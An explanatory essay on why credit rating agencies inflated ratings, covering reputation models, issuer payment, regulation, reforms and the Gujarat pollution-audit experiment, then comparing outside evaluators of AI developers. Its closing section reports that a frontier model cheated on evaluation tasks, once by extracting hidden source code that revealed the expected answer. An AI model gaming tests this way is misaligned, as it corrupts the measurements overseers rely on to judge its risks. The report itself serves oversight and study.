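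A rough calculation, much simpler than their model, shows why the share of income from complex products matters. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year and would lose half its fees for complex products if it rated them honestly. The boom in these products will soon end whatever the agency does, so exposure would make it lose only ten years of income from ordinary ratings. Assume the chance of exposure is 3 percent.

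| Share of income from complex products | Gain from inflating | Expected loss of ordinary income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $27 million |
| 44% | $22 million | $16.8 million |

The agency rates honestly in the first case and inflates its ratings in the second, which uses Moody's actual share for 2006. The true threshold is unknown, since it depends on the chance of exposure and on how much business an agency would lose by being honest, but the agencies' growing dependence on structured products increased their incentive to inflate ratings.

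On this account, the agencies' long record with corporate bonds did not guarantee honest ratings. It may have made inflated ratings worth selling, since no bank would have paid much for a AAA from a firm that nobody trusted.

As evidence, Mathis and colleagues report that the AAA share of subprime mortgage securities rose over about eight years, other things being equal. This support is weaker than it may seem, because optimism about house prices would also have led honest agencies to rate a larger share AAA, and because the reported rise conflicts with Ashcraft and colleagues' finding that standards tightened until the end of 2004.

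### A second reputation, among the banks

Investors and banks both form opinions of rating agencies, and banks notice which agencies are easy to deal with. In *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015), the economist Sivan Frenkel models an agency with a "double reputation", one for accuracy among investors and another for leniency among issuers.

An agency can show banks that it is lenient without losing investors' trust, because banks know more than investors do about the loans they are selling. If an agency gives a high rating to a pool that the bank knows to be poor, the bank learns that the agency is lenient. Investors see only the high rating, which looks the same as an honest one until the security fails.

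This is worth doing only if the issuer will soon come back with more deals, as the banks that arranged mortgage securities did. In the earlier example, an agency could gain a fee of 1 by inflating a rating, but it stayed honest because its expected loss was 2. If leniency on one deal also brings in later deals worth 3, the gain rises to 4 and the agency inflates. The expected loss is still 2, because neither the chance of exposure nor the value of the agency's reputation among investors has changed.

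The mortgage market had few enough banks for this to matter. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of subprime RMBS deals and 11 accounted for 92 percent of CDOs built on subprime securities. They also cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies rated large issuers' structured products more favorably, and Faltin-Traeger, who found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had rated an early deal favorably.

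Large issuers could also have received better ratings because their loans were better, and businesses normally stay with suppliers that satisfy them. An agency can profit from a reputation for leniency only while that reputation stays fairly private. If investors learned what the banks knew, they would discount the agency's ratings, and banks would no longer want them.

### New products have no record to lose

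All these models assume that an agency has a reputation that inflated ratings could damage. Hunt argues that this is false for a new kind of security, because no agency yet has a reputation for rating it.

In Hunt's example, investors pay for the ratings, no rule requires them, and everyone learns after one period whether they were good, so most of the usual explanations for bad ratings don't apply. A high-quality rating of a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, while a low-quality one costs him $500 because it leads him to a worse choice than he would have made without it. Investors can't tell in advance which they are getting, but they believe there is a 75 percent chance that the agency knows how to rate the product. The rating's expected value is therefore 0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $500, or $625.

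Suppose the agency knows that it can't rate the product well. It can publish a rating anyway and collect up to $625, or it can decline and collect nothing. After one period investors discover the truth and may never again pay for its ratings of this product. But that leaves the agency no worse off than if it had declined, because it could never have earned that later income honestly.

With the numbers in Hunt's example, buying the rating makes sense as long as agencies rate more than one in three new products well. Investors can therefore reasonably rely on ratings of new products even when they know that some are worthless.

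Hunt's conclusion depends on his view that a failure with new products does very little harm to an agency's other business. Moody's had rated Johnson & Johnson's bonds for nearly a century, and its failure with subprime CDOs gave investors who trusted those ratings little reason to doubt them. Trust may carry over more easily from established products to new ones, since a good record with corporate bonds makes investors more willing to try the agency's rating of a new product.

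Events after 2007 support him. The agencies' income from structured products fell, and so did their share prices. But the business of rating ordinary corporate bonds declined much less, and Moody's revenue from rating investment-grade bonds even rose. This is also a problem for the reassuring part of Mathis and colleagues' result, because income from ordinary ratings can keep an agency honest about complex products only if the agency would lose that income after inflating those products' ratings.

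Even the income the agencies lost from structured products overstates the penalty for their damaged reputations. Almost nobody issued new subprime securities after 2007, so an agency that had rated them honestly would have lost that business too. The damage to their reputations cost the agencies only what they lost beyond what an honest agency would have lost. By that measure the penalty was light, especially compared with the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. In 2005, though, the agencies could not have known the penalty would be light, and they may have feared worse.

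Hunt gives several reasons why an agency probably would not wait until it had learned to rate a new product properly, even if it hoped to earn more later by waiting. Some markets never develop without a rating, so there would be nothing to wait for. An agency may need to rate a product to learn how. And a competitor that starts earlier may build a reputation that keeps others out.

The argument fits CDOs built on subprime securities better than it fits RMBS. Banks had sold RMBS in tranches since the 1980s, and by 2006 the agencies had rated subprime deals for several years, so they had at least a short record to protect. The CDOs were newer and harder to model. Hunt also assumes that an agency knows when it can't rate a product well. If it wrongly believes it can, its bad ratings are honest errors, and no penalty to its reputation would have led it to decline the work.

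### Ratings that investors cannot do without

The argument so far has assumed that investors are free to stop using an agency's ratings. Partnoy argues that financial rules had largely taken away this freedom. If a rule requires or rewards a high rating, the rating is valuable even if it contains no useful information. Partnoy calls this value a regulatory license, because the agency in effect sells permission to do something that the rules would otherwise forbid or make expensive.

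He illustrates the idea with a company that grades meat, which he names Upton Sinclair, Inc. after the novelist who exposed the meatpacking industry. Shoppers pay for its grades, directly or through the price of the meat, because checking every cut themselves would cost more. If the company approves bad meat, shoppers stop trusting it and it loses its income.

Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved company. Competition weakens, because new companies need approval, and the approved ones can charge more. An approved company can also put its seal on meat full of fat and filler. Shoppers may know the seal is worthless, but they still can't buy meat without it, so the company needs to protect its reputation only with the department.

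Suppose an agency gains 1 by inflating a rating and has a 10 percent chance of being exposed and losing future income of 20. Its expected loss is 2, so inflating is unprofitable. But if 15 of the 20 comes from customers who need its ratings to satisfy a rule, the agency keeps that income after exposure as long as its regulatory approval lasts. Only 5 is then at risk, and the expected loss falls to 0.5, which makes inflating profitable.

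Moody's had operating margins above 50 percent for six years during the boom, according to a report that Bolton and colleagues cite. Profits that high give an agency a strong reason to protect its reputation only if they depend on investors' trust. If they come from rules instead, losing that trust does not put them at risk.

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price but required them to write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying speculative bonds, and a footnote referred them to the rating manuals. According to Partnoy, more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds did not meet this standard. Bankers protested that the government was delegating its judgment to private firms whose records did not justify doing so.

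These rules made ratings more valuable but did not name particular agencies, so they gave no firm a protected position. The SEC's rule for brokerage firms, proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975, gave some agencies that position through the NRSRO category. Hundreds of other rules then came to depend on ratings.

Private agreements had a similar effect. Hunt points out that CDO contracts often set a minimum average rating for the assets, that many investors limit themselves to certain grades, and that some bond contracts treat a downgrade as a default. An investor who has lost faith in an agency may still have to follow its ratings under a contract signed years earlier.

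Certifiers can keep a good reputation for a long time without regulation to support them. Partnoy's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurance companies founded in 1901 to test electrical and other appliances. In the 1920s it was a nonprofit with no regulatory support, yet consumers relied on its label. When one manufacturer gave four of its engineers watches worth $4,000 each after his product had passed, they reported him to the laboratory's president, who made him take the watches back. The insurers behind the laboratory had a reason to want strict tests because they would have had to pay for fires caused by bad appliances. Few rating agencies have had owners with a similar interest.

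Regulatory licenses alone can't explain why mortgage ratings failed when they did. The NRSRO rules had been in force for about thirty years by 2005, and corporate bond ratings had not failed on a similar scale. The rules made it safer for an agency to inflate ratings, but something else, such as the fees from structured products, must have made doing so more attractive than before.

### Bond yields before and after the rules

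If regulation makes ratings more important to investors, bond yields should follow ratings more closely after a new rule. In *Regulatory versus Informational Value of Bond Ratings*, Moreau (2007) tested this with American corporate bonds from eight different years, some before and some after the two waves of rules.

For each year, Moreau measured how much more the bonds yielded than government debt. He then checked whether ratings explained any differences in this gap that the companies' finances, such as debt relative to the value of their shares, did not. A higher F-statistic in the table means stronger evidence that yields varied with ratings among companies with similar finances.

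| End of year | Observations | F-statistic for ratings | Rules based on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 66 | 4.68 | None |
| 1932 | 45 | 5.80 | Bank valuation rule of 1931 |
| 1937 | 75 | 13.51 | Limits on bank purchases added in 1936 |
| 1949 | 59 | 8.21 | Bank rules, restated in 1938 |
| 1953 | 80 | 11.49 | Bank rules |
| 1971 | 109 | 8.17 | Bank rules |
| 1973 | 121 | 3.50 | Bank rules; brokerage rule proposed |
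| 1975 | 153 | 10.99 | Brokerage rule in force for six months |

Ratings helped explain yields in every year sampled, including 1927, when no regulation relied on them. But the link was strongest, and the individual grades mattered most, in 1937 among the earlier samples and in 1975 among the later ones. Once Moreau took the companies' finances into account, few neighboring grades had clearly different yields in 1971 and 1973, but the AAA, AA, A and BBB grades all did in 1975.

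The pattern fits the regulatory license explanation but does not prove it. The samples are small, with only eight bonds below investment grade in 1975, and Moreau used different financial measures for the 1970s than for the earlier years. The bank rules also stayed in force after 1937, so if they had caused the closer link, it might be expected to last, but it was weak in 1973. Recessions could also explain the pattern, because investors may pay more attention to default risk in bad times. One recession began in 1937, and another fell between the 1973 and 1975 samples. However, the link was fairly weak in 1932, in the depths of the Depression.

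Moreau leaves the cause open. In the abstract of a later version, Moreau (2009), also titled *Regulatory versus Informational Value of Bond Ratings*, he claims only that the value of ratings shows "some improvement" after the rules. Moreau set out to extend an earlier study by the economist Richard West, whose results were slightly different. West found that bonds below investment grade paid unusually high yields in 1949 and 1953, but not in 1927, 1932 or 1937. If the rules drove banks out of the market for such bonds, that would explain the higher yields, but not why other investors did not buy the bonds up.

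Neither study measures whether ratings became less accurate. A closer link between ratings and yields means that ratings mattered more to buyers, but it does not show that the agencies took advantage of this.

Historical research also suggests that regulators did not create the demand for ratings. Bernstein and colleagues found that ratings moved yields in 1909, and in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013) found growing reliance on the agencies in court records from before 1930. Regulators seem to have adopted a habit that courts and investors already had. In *A Century of Bond Ratings as a Business*, Moreau (2009) used a leading agency's historical accounts to study how the business grew, and gave more weight to issuer payment than to regulatory licenses.

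Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer (2009), in *Ratings performance, regulation and the Great Depression*, examined ratings of foreign government debt and found that superior forecasting can't explain why regulators began relying on the agencies in the 1930s. They argue that a major reason was that the agencies, which investors then paid, appeared freer from conflicts of interest than other financial firms. The agencies gave up this advantage when they began charging issuers in the 1970s, but regulators went on to rely on them more.

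### Payment or regulation

In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley defend the reputation argument against much of this criticism. In their model, reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings even when issuers pay. Some distortion remains because issuers don't have to disclose the ratings they buy. But they blame the worst of the problem on regulation, because rules that tie a bank's required capital to the ratings of its assets create a demand for high ratings for their own sake. They therefore call much of the concern about issuer payment a distraction.

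Payment by issuers need not ruin ratings. Investors who understand the arrangement can punish an agency for abusing it, and issuers have no use for ratings that nobody believes. The agencies had charged issuers for three decades before the mortgage failure. But a model in which reputation keeps ratings honest shows only that it can do so under certain conditions. Bolton and colleagues reach a different result largely because some investors in their model take ratings at face value, and Hunt does so because the agency in his has no track record with the new product.

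Regulation also can't easily explain why more payment went with higher ratings in both the S&P and Indian cases. S&P and Moody's were subject to the same financial rules when S&P began charging issuers. In India, the agencies that sold other services were subject to the same rules as the competitors that rated the same companies.

Regulation seems to make the conflict worse. The difference in India was larger near the grades that matter under investment rules. At those grades, many of the investors who might punish an agency for inflating ratings have to follow its ratings anyway. Taking ratings out of the rules would weaken this effect, but investors who take ratings on trust, new products and a few powerful banks could each still make it profitable to inflate a rating.

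## Other ways to pay and appoint certifiers

Proposals to reform credit ratings differ in which cause of bad ratings they address, and most of them create a new problem.

| What the reform changes | Example | What it would stop | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fee is due | The issuer pays in full before it sees the rating | An agency losing its fee because it gave a low rating | The agency has its money however carelessly it works |
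| What issuers disclose | The issuer publishes every rating it obtained | Hiding unfavorable ratings | Issuers ask for informal hints instead |
| Who pays | Investors pay | Pressure from issuers through the fee | Free riding, and investors who also want high ratings |
| Who chooses the agency | A central body assigns one | Rating shopping, and leniency to win business | Weak effort and political control |
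| Who bears the loss | The agency invests in what it rates | Profiting from a rating that it expects to fail | Agencies have too little money to share the losses |
| Whether rules require ratings | Regulators remove ratings from their rules | Demand for high grades regardless of their accuracy | Regulators need another measure of risk |

None of these reforms would have given the agencies advance knowledge of the fall in house prices. At best, a reform could have made them work harder on their forecasts, and some would have made them work less hard.

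### Paying in advance and publishing every rating

An agency that earns its full fee only when a deal goes ahead loses money by disappointing the bank. In an early attempt to change this, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that required issuers to pay for ratings up front (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

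An up-front fee protects the agency's income from the current deal but not from later ones. Suppose a bank brings an agency ten deals a year at $500,000 each. If the agency refuses to rate the first deal AAA, it keeps that $500,000, but the bank can take the other nine deals, worth $4.5 million in fees, to a competitor. The up-front fee therefore protects only a tenth of the income the agency would otherwise risk by refusing.

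Publishing every rating would work better against shopping. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, the highest rating was on average 0.56 notches too high. Investors who saw all three could average them, and the bias would disappear. The rule would also have to cover preliminary opinions, since banks did much of their shopping before ratings were final. Even then, a banker could sound out an analyst by telephone or work out the likely rating from the agency's published method.

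Disclosure would do less to prevent catering, because an agency that gives in to a bank before writing anything down has no unfavorable rating to disclose.

American law has relied more on disclosing conflicts than on disclosing unused ratings. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that SEC rules let an agency take issuers' money if it discloses the conflict and has a policy for managing it. Investors already knew that issuers paid, so they learned little from the disclosure about which ratings to doubt. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, has a more useful provision. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, it requires agencies to identify the five assumptions that would most affect a rating if they were wrong. A CDO buyer could then see how much the AAA rating depended on the assumption that mortgage pools would not fail together,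 whether or not the agency had chosen that assumption honestly.

### How the payer affects the agency's effort

Bad ratings can come from neglect as well as favoritism, so a new payer should also give the agency a reason to work hard. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh compare payers using a model in which the agency's effort is unobserved. In the basic version, the agency reports whatever it finds and the issuer can't shop for ratings, so effort is the only problem.

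A firm needs money for a project that is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The agency studies the project and gives it a high or a low rating. If the agency makes no effort, the rating is right half the time. More effort makes the rating more accurate but costs the agency more. Investors finance the project only if the rating is high.

The economists' numerical example is equivalent to a project that costs $100 and returns $180 if it succeeds. A good project succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an expected gain of $44, while a bad one succeeds 20 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $64. If investors think there is a 70 percent chance that the project is good, financing it without a rating produces an expected gain of $11.60. A rating that is right 80 percent of the time raises the expected gain to $20.80, before subtracting the cost of the agency's work, because investors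 avoid most of the bad projects.

A fee paid in advance gives the agency no reason to make an effort in a single deal. The best contract pays the agency only when the result suggests that it worked hard. If the project is likely to be good, the agency should earn its fee for a high rating followed by success, and if the project is likely to be bad, for a low rating. A high rating followed by failure should never earn a fee. If the agency can also lie about what it found, the contract has to reward both low ratings and high ratings followed by success. Otherwise the agency would do no work and always give whichever rating paid.

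In practice, agencies don't work under such contracts. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh treat the payments as a simplified model of reputation, where an accurate agency can charge more later. On this view, an up-front fee can still motivate effort if future fees depend on the agency's record.

A larger reward for accuracy produces more effort, so the payer matters because it limits how large the reward can be:

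- An issuer could raise money without a rating and keep the $11.60, so it won't accept less. This leaves at most $9.20 of the $20.80 for the agency.
- Investors don't care what the issuer could have earned without a rating. They compete with each other, make no profit either way and pass the cost of the rating on to the issuer. They can't charge the issuer more than it would pay for an unrated loan, but this still leaves about $12.20 for the agency.
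- A public body that wanted the best overall result could offer the agency up to the full $20.80.

The agency therefore works hardest for the public body and least hard for the issuer. If the project is too risky to finance without a rating, this difference disappears, because the issuer has no alternative and will give up the whole gain.

Investor payment isn't always the better arrangement, even when it makes ratings more accurate, because investors order too many ratings. If the project has a 95 percent chance of being good, financing it without a rating is worth $38.60. Requiring a rating that is right 80 percent of the time lowers that value to $32.80, because the agency wrongly rejects a fifth of the good projects. An issuer would skip the rating, but in the model investors still ask for one.

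Investor payment also works in the model only if investors who don't pay can't learn the rating. If they can, each investor waits for another to buy it, and nobody does. Publishing a rating reveals it to investors who haven't paid, but households and regulators can't use an unpublished rating to judge what a pension fund or insurer holds. Mandel adds that investors gain from a cautious rating before they buy a bond, because it lowers the price, but want the agency to be slow to downgrade once they own it. The evidence on Egan-Jones suggests that such pressures can affect ratings.

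Another way to encourage effort is to make the agency share the losses. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, selling the project to the agency would fully solve the effort problem. They dismiss this as impractical because agencies rate trillions of dollars of securities. Even a small share would be too much. Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities AAA in 2006, and 1 percent of that is $8.7 billion, more than the three big agencies' combined revenue in 2007.

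### Assigning the agency

If someone other than the issuer chooses the agency, the issuer can't shop for ratings or reward leniency with more business. Mathis and colleagues, who modeled how an agency uses up its reputation, proposed one such arrangement, called platform-pays. The issuer pays a central platform, such as a clearing house or an exchange, and the platform hires and pays the agency. The issuer and the agency have no commercial dealings, and the agency's fee doesn't depend on its rating.

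If banks no longer chose which agency rates their securities, a reputation among them for leniency would be worthless to an agency. Having investors pay for ratings has less of this advantage, because a large investor can still reward an agency that gives it the ratings it wants.

*Reforming the Rating Agencies*, a briefing paper by James Lardner for the American think tank Demos, argued for a similar scheme that the economist David Raboy had outlined in January 2009. An independent clearinghouse would assign each security to an agency at random. The agency's pay would depend on the security's complexity, and a small charge on financial transactions would fund the system. The clearinghouse would compare the agencies' records, give more work to the accurate ones and suspend the worst.

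Under Lardner's proposal, agencies would also be paid if they decided a security was too complicated to rate. This addresses Hunt's problem with new products, which is that an agency earns nothing by admitting it can't rate one well.

In November 2009, two members of the House Financial Services Committee, Brad Sherman and Stephen Lynch, proposed a clearinghouse inside the SEC. According to Demos, none of their colleagues challenged it on practical grounds, but several objected to imposing such a large change on the business. Senator Al Franken promoted a similar plan, and Congress included a weaker version as section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act.

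Section 939F required the SEC to study ways of assigning agencies to the initial ratings of structured products, and then to adopt Franken's system unless it found an alternative that would serve the public better. The SEC reported to Congress in 2012, and Mandel notes that SEC advisory committees returned to the question of who should pay in 2019 and 2020. But Bush found that by 2022 the SEC had adopted neither Franken's system nor an alternative. The best known American remedy for rating shopping has therefore not been tried in structured products, the market for which Congress intended it.

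Mandel thinks the assignment system would have worked badly. An agency that gets the same share of assignments however well it performs has little reason to spend money on better analysis, so ratings might become less biased but also less accurate. Agencies might also set initial ratings too low so that they could avoid embarrassing downgrades later. A government body would have to decide which agencies could take part, and those agencies might then be reluctant to downgrade the government's debt.

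Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model supports the objection about effort if the clearinghouse pays a flat fee and ignores accuracy, but not if accurate agencies earn more, as Lardner proposed. A central body that wants accurate ratings could get more effort from agencies than an issuer could, and agencies would have no reason to undercut each other's fees, since a lower fee would not win them more work.

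Accuracy is hard to measure quickly because even overrated AAA securities seldom default in ordinary years. Mandel argues that a fair comparison takes a whole credit cycle, from one boom to the next. A clearinghouse could compare agencies sooner on lower-rated debt, which defaults more often, but an agency that was good at rating it might still misjudge AAA debt.

The European Union changed less. Bush describes rules that make some issuers of structured products change agencies periodically, and other rules that require two ratings. Rotation shortens the relationship in which an agency can profit from being lenient, although the issuer still chooses the next agency. Requiring two ratings makes it harder to shop for a favorable one, but CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those with one rating. A second rating is therefore weak protection if both agencies want the bank's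 business.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested random assignment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, though no one has tested it in a rating market. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

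The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But the regulator seldom acted on the audits because it didn't trust them. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

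The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The economists assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to use the one it got.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
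3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks typically took place about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

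Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In their ordinary reports, auditors put only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, while the back-checks put 59 percent above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. A reading just under the limit was probably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

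Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit.

The improvement came from the same auditors reporting differently, not from finding more honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The economists compared each firm's reports under the two systems, using both years' data, and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system.

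Plants under the new system also polluted less. The economists measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

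The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them probably remained above the limit. More honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

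The economists tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got the same package of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. A regulator that copied only random assignment would not know how much of the 80 percent reduction to expect.

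Duflo and colleagues found some evidence about individual parts. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, after falling during the first year as plants cleaned up. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence for back-checks, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, apparently because they realized they could be checked again.

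The economists expect the parts to depend on each other. If auditors receive higher pay without back-checks, they can keep the money and still invent readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings auditors business, which counteracts the back-checks. If an assigned auditor receives less than the work costs, it has a reason to skip the measurements.

Back-checks would be harder to apply to credit ratings because nobody can measure a bond's chance of default, whereas an engineer can return to a factory within days and measure the same pollutant. The closest equivalent is a second team that repeats the analysis. At the agency that Griffin and Tang studied, the surveillance team did something similar and often reached less favorable results, but the agency seems to have ignored those results. A second team might also share the first team's mistakes. If both teams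 had expected house prices to keep rising, the second would have confirmed the first's AAA ratings.

A back-check could still catch ratings that depart from the agency's own method, which was a large part of the problem with CDOs. It would be less useful against an honest mistake that most of the industry shared.

The Gujarat results cover only two years, and the economists warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude. According to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), India's new national rules assign registered environmental auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could weaken the auditors' credibility. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on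 each other, the effect of the new rules will also depend on who pays the auditors and who checks their work.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, in order to weaken the regulatory license that Partnoy described. Unlike the plan to assign agencies, this reform went ahead. Bank regulators, for example, replaced the ratings of structured products in their capital rules with a formula based on the tranche's place in the payment order and on how many of the underlying loans are in trouble.

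Using a formula removes the incentive to please clients, but the formula can still be wrong, and banks can look for securities whose risk it understates. Demos opposed removing every reference to ratings, arguing that many investors can't assess complex securities without a reliable guide.

Ratings also kept much of their official role. American insurers' capital requirements still depend on them. Mandel points out that the Federal Reserve's 2020 pandemic program to buy corporate bonds used ratings to decide which bonds qualified. Private contracts refer to ratings too, and Congress did not tell lenders to change those contracts.

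### Loans after the settlements

The American government also tried to change the agencies' behavior through the courts. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to end the Justice Department's case against it, and Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. Both admitted that they had not followed their own standards when rating structured products and renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings. Mandel emphasizes that neither case produced a finding of fraud, but the settlements left that question undecided.

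In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana tested whether S&P's settlement made a difference. The market for new subprime securities had almost disappeared, so researchers could not use it to tell whether the agencies had changed. Herpfer and Maturana instead used loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, which companies had continued to take out.

Disney's $2.25 billion credit line from 2005 is an example of such a loan. If S&P had cut Disney's rating from A+ to A, the interest rate would have stayed the same. A cut from A to A- would have raised the rate by one basis point, which would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. An agency that cares only about credit risk should ignore this difference, but one that wants to please its client will be more reluctant to make the cut from A to A-.

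The study covers 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers from 2000 through 2016. On average, a borrower had a 2.6 percent chance of a downgrade in any quarter. When a downgrade would cost the borrower about 12 basis points more than usual, this chance fell by 0.67 percentage points, or roughly one-fourth. Agencies also took about five months longer to make the more expensive downgrades. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate and when the borrower was likely to bring the agency more fees.

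Companies that expect to do well might choose loans with steep penalties for a downgrade, since they don't expect to pay them. Herpfer and Maturana therefore looked at changes in the cost of a downgrade during the life of the same loan and found a larger effect. The effect remained when they left out each loan's first two years, when managers' private information should matter most. It also became stronger for oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices collapsed in 2014. Everyone could see that these companies were in trouble, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from companies hiding bad news better when downgrades are expensive.

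The effect did not weaken after S&P settled. The economists also found no sign of improvement after the 2008 crisis, when the agencies might already have feared lawsuits. This is better evidence that the conflict of interest survived than that the settlements achieved nothing. The data end in December 2016, less than two years after S&P settled and before Moody's settled, and downgrades are rare enough that the economists could have missed a small improvement. The settlements also concerned structured products, while these loans went to ordinary companies.

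Banks charged more at the outset for loans that made a downgrade expensive, which suggests that they expected the agencies to be slow to downgrade. Investors who later bought such loans seem to have allowed less for this delay, and banks were more likely to sell them. This part of the study rests on only 75 traded loans. If the pattern holds more widely, the lenders best able to discipline the agencies can pass much of the risk to buyers who know less.

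### Issuer payment today

The rules inside agencies have changed more than the way they earn money. The Dodd-Frank Act bars people who sell ratings from influencing those who produce them, and agencies must review the work of an analyst who leaves to join a company they recently rated. But Bush reports that in 2015 SEC examiners still found senior analysts at some agencies discussing fees with clients. The SEC made recommendations but did not suspend any registrations. In 2022 it made new allegations of catering in ratings of mortgage securities, which Herpfer and Maturana cite as a sign that the old behavior returned when that market recovered.

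Issuers paid for 99 percent of outstanding ratings from NRSROs in 2011, and issuer payment remains the norm. The three big agencies still accounted for about 95 percent of outstanding bond ratings worldwide in 2019, according to the SEC figures that Bush quotes.

Some ratings have also become harder for outsiders to check. American insurers hold debt with private ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer and its investors. An insurer can use such a rating to calculate how much capital it needs, but other investors and researchers can't compare the rating with the debt's later performance. This removes some of the public scrutiny that defenders of issuer payment rely on. The main parties that see the rating are the issuer, which wants a high grade, and the insurer, which may also want one.

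In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators set common standards, adopted a procedure that, from 2026, lets its analysts challenge a rating they think misstates the risk. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the procedure provides a second opinion from people the issuer does not pay, but they can only repeat the analysis and can't measure the risk directly.

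## Outside auditors of AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish claims about how dangerous those models are. Customers, regulators and the public can't check most of these claims because the developers hold the evidence. Outside evaluators now examine some of that evidence. As with rating agencies, their independence depends on who pays them, who chooses them, who controls what they can see and publish, and whether their approval gives the developer a legal advantage.

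METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and whether people could lose control of them, has the longest public record of any evaluator. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for this work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. This free access has some value, but a developer that dislikes a report has no fee to withhold.

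### Who has the last word on a report

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model, its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither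 figure. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only meant to catch confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

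Three months later METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access over the internet. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. In November METR (2026) published a summary for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same terms. Investors would distrust a rating agency that let issuers edit its reports, although METR could refuse to sign a text it disagreed with.

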